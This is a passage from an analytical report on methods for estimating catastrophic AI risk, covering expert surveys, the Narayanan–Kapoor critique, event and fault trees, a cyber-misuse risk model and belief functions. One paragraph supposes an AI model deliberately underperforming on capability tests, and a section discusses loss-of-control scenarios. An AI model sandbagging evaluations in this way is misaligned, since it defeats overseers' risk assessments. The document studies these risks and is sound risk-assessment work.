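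The Delphi experts may be more worried than other specialists. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Even if everyone else in that group thought the risk was zero, including them would have cut the average to about a fifth of its value, so non-response alone could not have raised it from 0.35% to 21.5%. But this calculation covers only invited people, who were already involved with AI risk. Asking experts to rate only their own subjects may also have raised the estimates, since people often choose a subject because they are worried about it.

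The Delphi study also differs from the tournament and LEAP in reporting averages rather than medians, and a minority of very high answers can pull an average up. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the average and median are likely to differ most there. The study's data are public, so an assessor could calculate the medians before using the results.

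### What the answer format does

The five boxes may have influenced the answers. When people divide probability among categories, they tend towards an even split, so their answers depend on how many categories the form has. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated it in five studies in 2005. They suggested that people start by giving each category the same share and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

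With five levels of harm, an even split gives 20% to catastrophe. A simple way to describe the pull is

reported probability = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × *b*

where *n* is the number of categories, *b* is what the person would say without the pull and *w* is its strength, from 0 to 1. An expert who believes that the chance is 1% would report 10.5% if *w* is one half. On a scale with ten levels, only one of them catastrophic, the same expert would report 5.5%. If *w* is just one quarter, an expert who believes the chance is zero would still report 5%, which is the floor that all 24 risks stayed above with mitigations.

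It is only an inference that this happened in the Delphi study, because every expert saw the same five levels and there is no comparison with a different number. The pull also seems not to have been overwhelming, since in the second scenario the experts moved the figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12% on the same scale. A pull towards 20% cannot explain why the two highest results were above 20%. It more plausibly explains the many risks between 5% and 15%. Researchers could test for it by giving half the panel a scale with more levels below catastrophe.

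People also tend to avoid answers close to 0 or 100%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people overestimate the chance of rare events, and that the problem can remain in group averages because averaging does not remove an error most people share. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates what he calls humility bias with an invented friend who knows little about volcanoes. The friend puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

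Surveys by the tournament's organisers suggest that the format of a question can greatly change the answer. When they asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

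Answers given as "1 in X" are not necessarily right. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at 0.0043%, about 650 times the graduates' figure for all causes together. The low-probability examples may have pulled the graduates' answers too far down, just as percentages may have pulled them up.

The experiment also changed both the format and the examples. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a follow-up to separate them, in which one group would see examples of rare events as percentages and the other would see common events as "1 in X". An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, who had not given much thought to this kind of framing. Experts who have considered the question for years may be harder to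 influence than the public. The grid operator could test its panel by asking half for a percentage and the other half how many of 10,000 grids would black out. If the answers fall in different bands, the entry depends on the format of the question.

Even professional surveyors can misread the answers to a complicated question. The institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had misinterpreted a question asking people to predict other people's judgements.

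### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any of these forecasts. They claim that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, that all three fail for human extinction from AI, and that a state needs better reasons than such forecasts before it restricts what people can do. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to companies using such forecasts privately.

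The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class, or set of similar cases, is perfect, but some fit better than others. An insurer's predictions about car accidents may vary by 20% depending on which drivers it compares, which is accurate enough for setting a premium. But the usual comparisons for AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

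Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament study, replied that governments already have to think about risks without a clear reference class. Nuclear escalation is an example, because only one war has involved nuclear weapons. It can still be useful to ask how the risk would change depending on the outcome of a particular battle. This is a better argument for making estimates than for relying on any particular one. Freitas-Groff's estimates for AI differed more than a thousandfold depending on the reference class, and a government that acts on one of them has to explain why it did not choose another.

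The second way is to deduce a probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no such theory.

Plenty of data would not solve this problem. In a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, the number of deaths follows a regular mathematical pattern. titotal extends that pattern to an attack that kills everyone and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover death tolls across three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends them by another seven. A slight bend in the curve would change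 the estimate a thousandfold.

Hickman responded that everyone who makes policy relies on a model, whether or not they write it down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a prediction about technology and politics, and it has no more theory behind it than the forecasts they reject. Hickman's response is fair, but it counts equally against both sides.

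The third way to justify a probability is to ask people to trust a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that participants in the tournament mostly offered speculation that anyone could have offered. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

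Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe, because overestimating rare events hardly affects a forecaster's score. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

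These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions in the example. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical wherever they agree, which removes most of the noise. About 100,000 questions are then enough on the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%. So it is possible to find out whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events, but much harder for very rare ones. If G's lowest answer were 0.01%, detecting the exaggeration would again take about 100,000 questions, all about events rarer than that. Even a forecaster who is good at predicting floods and coups could be wrong about AI.

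Hickman suggested using AI questions with nearer deadlines. People who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress would lose credibility when they dismiss the risk, and forecasts that change as evidence arrives are more useful than fixed ones. For example, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus raised the probability of an invasion from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still publishing articles saying it would not happen.

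So far, the tournament's results do not support using short-term accuracy to choose whom to trust on extinction, because the more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk. The results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer superforecasters to AI experts, since superforecasters were no more accurate overall and were worse at predicting AI progress.

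The last premise is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing certain AI models openly, for instance, would burden the companies and researchers who use them, and they could reasonably ask for stronger evidence than a panel's estimate of 3%.

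Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) view such judgements more favourably, observing that policy already rests on beliefs about one-off events, such as whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement. Ministers rarely have a frequency or a theory for these events, and nobody expects them to wait for one. Even so, a diplomat can usually give reasons that the public can examine. This suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for an explanation with every probability, but that a good explanation doesn't have to be a reference class or a proven theory.

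Unreliable estimates are not a reason to assume that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. People who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to the risk, so those who oppose restrictions may also need to justify their position.

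As with a safety argument that might be flawed, a high estimate can make up most of the overall probability even when it is given little weight. A minister who gives a 5% estimate a 2% chance of being right ends up with an overall probability of at least 0.1%. To avoid Pascal's mugging, the minister should first decide whether the reasons behind the estimate justify giving it any weight.

Governments can make some decisions without resolving this disagreement. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. A government allocating a small budget would not have needed to know which group was right, but a law that stops AI development would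 need much more agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have kept their position. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they still held that probability estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis and recommended policies that make society more resilient. Narayanan also co-wrote the first LEAP report. This is consistent with their 2024 essay, which supported forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects, but LEAP has since added questions about catastrophes. Another critic, titotal, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and regards the estimates as more likely to confuse people than to help them.

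The argument is about extinction, so it applies less strongly to smaller harms. A loss of $100 billion has some precedents, and Saeri and colleagues note that records of cybercrime can partly anchor estimates in that area. The grid operator is in an even better position, because engineers understand power systems well enough to simulate failures. They therefore have a theory for at least half of the problem, but they lack a theory of how the agent will behave.

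### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these surveys assume that people know what they are assigning probabilities to. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Dark Speculation*. Doctors testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it. Advanced AI, by contrast, could cause harms that nobody has thought of. In standard probability theory, the chances of all the separate outcomes must add up to 100%, and nobody can check that when some of the outcomes are unknown.

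An assessor can avoid part of the difficulty by defining the outcome by its size, which makes the event clear even if its causes are unclear. "More than a million deaths" includes deaths from causes that nobody has imagined, and "the whole network loses supply" includes every possible way of losing it.

People judge how likely an event is by thinking of ways it could happen. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have added the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. The Delphi experts considered 24 named risks and might have missed a 25th in the same way. This would make their estimates of the total danger too low, while the five-box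 scale may have made their individual estimates too high.

Carpenter and colleagues want one team to keep writing detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Each new account describes a possible disaster that no one had imagined, so the underwriters can at least try to estimate its probability and cost. The proposal still depends on their judgement, and it cannot show how many possible disasters remain unimagined.

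The grid operator could test its own panel for this problem. One group of experts would estimate the overall chance that the agent causes a blackout, and another would estimate the chance from each cause on a list that includes "any other cause". If the second group assigns almost no probability to "any other cause", the operator should ask the group for evidence that the list is nearly complete.

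## Can the path to a catastrophe be broken into steps that can be estimated?

The dispatch agent has never caused a national blackout, but some of the events that would have to come first are fairly ordinary. Protective equipment fails, controllers overlook warnings, and local faults sometimes spread. If the operator builds a risk model, which describes the path to a blackout as a series of steps, it can estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists and then combine the results.

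Some industries need risk models. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. As Murray and colleagues point out, that is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. No manufacturer could demonstrate such a low rate with test flights alone.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one event and maps what could follow, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. The operator's tree could start with an instruction from the agent that might destabilise the grid. For simplicity, the tree allows for at most one such instruction in five years.

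| Step | Probability | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a harmful instruction | 0.2 | A trial alongside the human controllers |
| The automatic limits fail to block it | 0.1 | Equipment tests and maintenance records |
| The controllers miss it | 0.2 | Exercises in a simulator |
| The disturbance spreads nationally | 0.25 | Computer models of the grid, records of past faults |

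Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already gone wrong. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is in the lowest band.

The tree also gives the chances of milder outcomes: 18% that the limits block a harmful instruction, 1.6% that the controllers catch one that got past the limits, and 0.3% that an outage occurs but stays local. The operator can check some of these figures against experience. If the limits block three harmful instructions in the first year, the 0.2 estimate for a harmful instruction was almost certainly too low, and the operator can correct it long before any blackout.

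A fault tree works backward from the blackout to its possible causes, then to the causes of each of those. An AND gate joins causes that must all be present, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Suppose the limits fail if someone has entered the wrong settings (6%) or the equipment is faulty (4%). If the two are independent, the chance that the limits fail is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.1, which is the figure in the event tree.

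Fault trees are good at revealing weak points. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component failures that causes the whole system to fail. A cut set of four separate failures indicates that the system has several layers of protection, while a cut set of only one means that a single fault can make the whole system fail.

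### One fault behind several safeguards

Suppose the agent, the automatic limits and the controllers' display all use the same data feed. If the feed is corrupted, the agent could issue a harmful instruction, the limits could fail to recognise it, and the display could show a healthy grid. The operator now estimates a 0.5 chance that the limits fail and a 0.9 chance that the controllers miss the instruction. The product is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 2.25%, which is two bands higher.

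The original 0.1 and 0.2 could both have come from careful tests. If engineers tested each safeguard separately, with a healthy feed, they could not have seen the problem.

This kind of dependence can be represented by a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each event and arrows from each event to those it directly influences. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of the events that influence it. In the grid example, the corrupted feed would have arrows to both safeguards. The figures of 0.5 and 0.9 follow if 44% of harmful instructions are caused by a corrupted feed, which always disables the limits and hides the error from the controllers 99% of the time, and if the safeguards otherwise perform as they did in the tests.

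Even if the shared fault were behind only slightly more than 2% of harmful instructions, the total would be above the lowest band. An operator that has tested its safeguards thoroughly may therefore learn more from looking for what those safeguards share than from testing each one again.

The network can also update its probabilities as evidence comes in. If the limits fail during a real incident, the chance that the feed is corrupted rises from 44% to 89%, so the controllers should stop trusting their display. But arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, which makes feedback hard to represent. For example, controllers may pay less attention after months without an error, which gives the agent more freedom and changes how often errors matter. The tables also grow quickly, and an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs one with 1,024 rows.

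### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example of this approach in 1975. Its Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at American nuclear plants. Jackson and colleagues credit the study with showing that the approach was feasible. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, although no commercial reactor of the types it covered had ever melted down.

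In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but not the precision of the results. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. Its reasons included poor data, questionable statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. In January 1979 the Commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

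Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, an indicator light suggested it was closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The study had not predicted this particular accident, but it had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the total risk. The review group had complained that regulators were paying too little attention to that finding. The study's account of where reactors were vulnerable was therefore more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

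### A risk model for AI-assisted cyber attacks

Murray and colleagues published a method for AI in December 2025 that follows the same tradition. They divide the annual harm from a type of attack into four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the harm rises about fivefold, to $253 million. An assessor who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

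The method has six steps. The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The categories they used for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations, so they kept only those that were realistic and, in most cases, had happened before. They then break each scenario into parameters, including the chance that each stage of the attack succeeds. Next they use crime statistics, case studies and expert review to estimate a baseline, which is the harm to expect if attackers get no significant help from AI.

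The fourth step is to choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI system is. In the fifth, experts use the IDEA protocol to connect the benchmarks to the parameters. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate what a parameter would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten. The last step combines the estimates in a simulation.

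This lets an assessor use a new AI model's test scores to look up a new risk estimate without convening another panel. But every parameter then depends on the scores. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that in a fuller risk model, this possibility would outweigh every other parameter. The problem is the same as with the corrupted data feed, except that the shared fault is in the assessment itself.

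A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. Two covered sabotage of critical infrastructure, such as a regional electricity company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how much AI would help attackers. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, for which each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated a panel of five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

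With the AI available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and email fraud had the largest increase. Expected harm was much higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase. AI tended to help most with breaking into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI has advanced a long way since October 2025.

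The simulated panel is a serious weakness. For the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the total would be 97% too low if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated panel did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios, which had no human panel for comparison, may therefore be far too low.

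### Means, medians and Monte Carlo simulation

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell below the baseline when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to have come from the shape of the experts' ranges. Some baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of extreme values, and the experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones. This can lower the mean considerably even if the most likely value hardly changes.

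The same thing can happen in the grid example. Suppose the operator thinks each of the four probabilities is equally likely to be a quarter of its estimate, equal to it, or four times as high. The median of the 81 possible combinations is still 0.1%, but the average depends on whether the errors are related.

| Errors in the four estimates | Median | Mean | Band for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | below 0.2% |
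| Independent | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2 to 1% |
| All in the same direction | 0.1% | 8.6% | 5 to 25% |

If the errors are independent, a low value at one step often offsets a high value at another. If they all have the same cause, such as engineers who are too optimistic about the agent, there is a one in three chance that all four probabilities are too low by a factor of four. The blackout risk would then be 25.6%, and this possibility accounts for nearly all of the mean risk.

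The mean is the right figure for the form. If the operator thinks there is a one in three chance that the risk is 25.6%, it can't also believe that the overall chance of a blackout is 0.1%. The median shows only that the true risk is as likely to be above 0.1% as below it. When the inputs range over several orders of magnitude, the operator should report both the mean and the median, because a large gap between them means that the result depends on unlikely but very bad values.

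Analysts can use a Monte Carlo simulation when the inputs can take any value in a range, which makes it impossible to list every combination. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The analyst can then use the distribution of results to find the mean, the median and the chance of exceeding any given level of harm.

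Murray and colleagues take all the values in each round from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates are used together. They do not model some other connections. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that succeeded more often, but the number of attackers in the model does not depend on the chance of success. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total if the damage from a few attacks could be enormous, and suggest modelling extreme losses separately.

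### Bands instead of exact inputs

An assessor who can't justify choosing a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.1 may prefer a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses bands for both likelihood and severity, because exact probabilities for events without precedent would give a false impression of precision. Its six severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic and cover harms including deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. An assessor works through a spreadsheet, which produces a report card of the estimated risks.

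Murray and colleagues analyse a few scenarios in detail, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to search broadly and systematically for harms that nobody has thought of. The assessor lists what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Taking these features one at a time, the assessor supposes that each is as strong as it could plausibly be and asks what harm would become possible. The assessor then traces paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

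The framework also separates harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by competence. This distinction would be useful to the grid operator, whose event tree covers an agent that makes a mistake. An agent that is very good at cutting costs could also cause harm, by learning to run the grid with as little reserve power as the rules allow. The automatic limits would not stop this, because no single instruction would look harmful.

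Uncertainty still builds up from step to step when probabilities are given as bands. If a path has three steps, each with a probability between 3% and 30%, the product could be anything from 0.003% to 2.7%, a range that overlaps three of the five UK bands. Under the framework, assessors who disagree should examine each other's reasons and choose the highest reasonable estimates. This guards against wishful thinking, but the added caution multiplies across the steps. If the operator doubled all four probabilities in its event tree to be safe, the result would be 16 times as high. It would be clearer to use best estimates for the steps and add a safety margin once, at the end.

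### Missing paths and long chains

The operator's 0.1% covers only one path to a blackout. If the operator finds two more that are independent and equally likely, such as the agent running short of reserve or shutting down during a software update, the total is about 0.3%, which is one band higher. Modellers can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens in a way they have not thought of. Murray and colleagues leave this term at zero for simplicity, which amounts to assuming that their model includes every way an attack can succeed.

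Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current methods produce lower bounds because they count only the paths someone has listed. A lower bound that is already too high can justify action, since discovering another path would not reduce the risk, but a lower bound can't justify approving a system. A form has only one field for the result, so a reader may mistake a lower bound for a best estimate. There is also no objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough.

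Dividing a path into more steps does not necessarily help. Smaller steps are easier to match with data, but as Murray and colleagues note, an expert who estimates a whole stage at once can allow for routes that a detailed model leaves out. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps also tends to give a small number, even when no single step looks unlikely. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a product of 0.1%. If the right figure for each step were 60%, the product would be 0.6%, about six times as high.

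The numbers come out too low partly because people forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps have happened. A controller may notice 80% of errors on an ordinary day. But if the agent has issued a dangerous instruction and the limits have let it through, whatever caused those two failures may also make the controller more likely to miss the error.

In the best-known model of this kind for advanced AI, published in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, with probabilities between 40% and 95%. The product was about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the two lowest probabilities from 40% to 57% would have doubled the original product, and few people could say with confidence which of those figures is better. The steps still help show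 where two people disagree. As with a list of causes, an assessor can check the product against a separate estimate of the overall probability.

Like any safety argument, even a complete model could rest on a mistaken assumption.

### Misuse and loss of control

These methods work best for misuse, because criminals were attacking computer systems long before AI could help them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts panels on cyber attacks, which can draw on decades of incident data, with panels on biological weapons, which rely mainly on expert judgement. The absence of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the baseline.

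The crime data are incomplete because victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputation and attackers say little about their failures. This makes the proportion of attacks that succeed hard to measure. The baseline for attacks without AI will also become harder to update, because recent examples will be difficult to find as more criminals use AI.

A baseline of zero stays zero no matter how much AI is assumed to multiply it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. The modeller then has to estimate directly how many would try with help from AI, which takes away the main advantage of starting from crime data.

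Loss of control has no baseline in this sense, because people can't lose control of an AI system they don't have. Murray and colleagues believe their method could still work, since modellers can divide the scenario into steps and measure the harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that event trees need a clear starting event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually, and that they can miss dangers from interactions between parts that all work properly.

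Each position seems right about some cases. A harmful instruction from the dispatch agent is a clear starting event. But suppose the controllers gradually lose their skills because the agent does nearly all the work, and the operator removes manual controls that no one uses. After ten years, nobody could run the grid without the agent, and it would be hard to say when control was lost. An event tree would cover this only if someone had thought to include the loss of skills as a cause of later failures.

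Researchers now have some evidence about individual steps towards loss of control, such as the rate of intrusions in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. They still have no data on the later steps, from an intrusion to a catastrophe that people cannot stop.

### Problems that the 2026 workshop left open

Jackson and colleagues (2026) list dependence between steps among the main unsolved problems. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models assume the parameters are independent. This is rarely justified for AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But estimates of how strongly parameters depend on each other are uncertain too, and adding 45 of them could make the result less reliable. This is a good argument for small models that include the one or two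 shared causes most likely to matter.

Specialists have not agreed on when to use event trees, fault trees or Bayesian networks, and results from different kinds of model are hard to compare. Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, although both sides adapt. Workshop participants generally thought that modellers should update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only on set dates. They could not agree on how often to update, and worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

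Nobody can fully validate a model of catastrophes, but researchers can test parts of one. For example, they can give some novice hackers help from AI and others none, then compare the difference in their results with the model's prediction. Murray and colleagues hope to register such predictions before the experiments take place. The grid operator could similarly predict how often the controllers will miss errors in a simulator with a corrupted data feed, and then run the exercise.

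Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different totals, the same safeguard may help most in all of them. Suppose one team of engineers thinks a corrupted feed causes 44% of harmful instructions and another thinks the figure is 3%. Their estimates of the blackout risk are 2.25% and about 0.25%, which belong in different bands on the form. Giving the limits and the display their own data feeds would bring both estimates down to about 0.1%, while halving the number of harmful instructions would leave them at about 1.1% and 0.12%. Both teams would therefore install the separate feeds first.

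## Can an assessment record ignorance instead of a single number?

The two teams of engineers put the blackout risk at 2.25% and 0.25%, and nobody has the data to tell which is right. If the operator averages them and ticks "1 to 5%", readers cannot tell that anyone was unsure. The operator could instead record an interval, rate the evidence behind the number, or state how much of the evidence supports each side and how much is missing.

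### Probability intervals

An interval gives the lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, gives an engineering example. A system has failed because of one of three components. An expert on component A puts the chance that A was responsible at 30% but knows nothing about B or C. Since the three probabilities must add up to 100%, an analyst might split the remaining 70% evenly and report 35% for each. Those figures look as well supported as the expert's 30%, but there is no evidence for the even split. An interval of 0 to 70% for component B would represent the evidence more accurately.

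The grid operator could use an interval to reflect its uncertainty about how often its two safeguards fail together. In tests, the automatic limits miss 10% of harmful instructions and the controllers miss 20%. If the two failures never coincide, no harmful instructions get past both safeguards. If the controllers miss everything that the limits miss, 10% get through. With the event tree's other two figures, a 20% chance of a harmful instruction and a 25% chance that the disturbance spreads, the blackout risk is between 0 and 0.5%. The event tree's answer of 0.1% lies inside this interval, but it depends on the two failures being independent. The interval still relies on the tests, though, and the 2.25% estimate for a corrupted feed is well outside it.

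Intervals can become too wide to use. With the fourfold errors considered earlier, the event tree's result could be anywhere from 0.0004% to 25.6%, a range that overlaps all five bands on the form. Readers may also misunderstand the endpoints. An expert's 90% range leaves a 10% chance that the true value is outside it, while the true value must fall within the interval for the two safeguards if the test results are right. The form should specify which kind of interval to enter.

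### A probability with a rating of the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale expresses probabilities in words, such as "very likely" for at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

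Authors can state their confidence without giving a likelihood. In 2021 the panel wrote that a major system of Atlantic currents would very likely weaken this century. It gave no probability for an abrupt collapse before 2100, and said only that it had medium confidence that one would not happen. Scientists have never measured such a collapse as it happened, so the collapse forecast is the closer parallel to the grid operator's problem.

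If the operator's form had a confidence rating like the one in the UK risk register, the operator could write "1 to 5%, low confidence", and another operator with a thoroughly studied system could write "1 to 5%, high confidence". The rating is easy to add to an existing form and requires no new mathematics.

A confidence rating does not show whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low. It also has no agreed place in a risk matrix, so it does not help a manager rank "below 0.2%, low confidence" against "1 to 5%, high confidence". Adding a short reason solves part of the problem. "Low confidence, because nobody has tested the safeguards with a corrupted feed" suggests that the figure is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate, and identifies the missing test.

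### Belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, was developed by Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in the 1970s. Pichon's *Introduction to belief functions* (2025) includes reliability and risk analysis among the theory's current applications. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the research centre CSET, Lohn (2026) proposes applying it to AI catastrophes, arguing that uncertainty about them comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance and that a single probability mixes the two.

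Lohn explains the theory with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and does not know what is on the other three. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because every face except the two blank ones could have a star. If asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, since one of the three faces they have seen has a star.

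Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The theory is most useful when the evidence concerns the reliability of a source. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, the triplet for Mustard's guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The remaining 20% is ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right. An analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable can discount the expert's triplet in the same way. The analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

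Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but the brief recommends that they also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The second question could be especially useful to the grid operator, because a supplier that calls a blackout very unlikely would have to list its evidence.

### Combining two experts

If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, the analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

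If the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 are ignorance, the triplets (evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against, ignorance) are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert provides evidence for a catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. The plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe.

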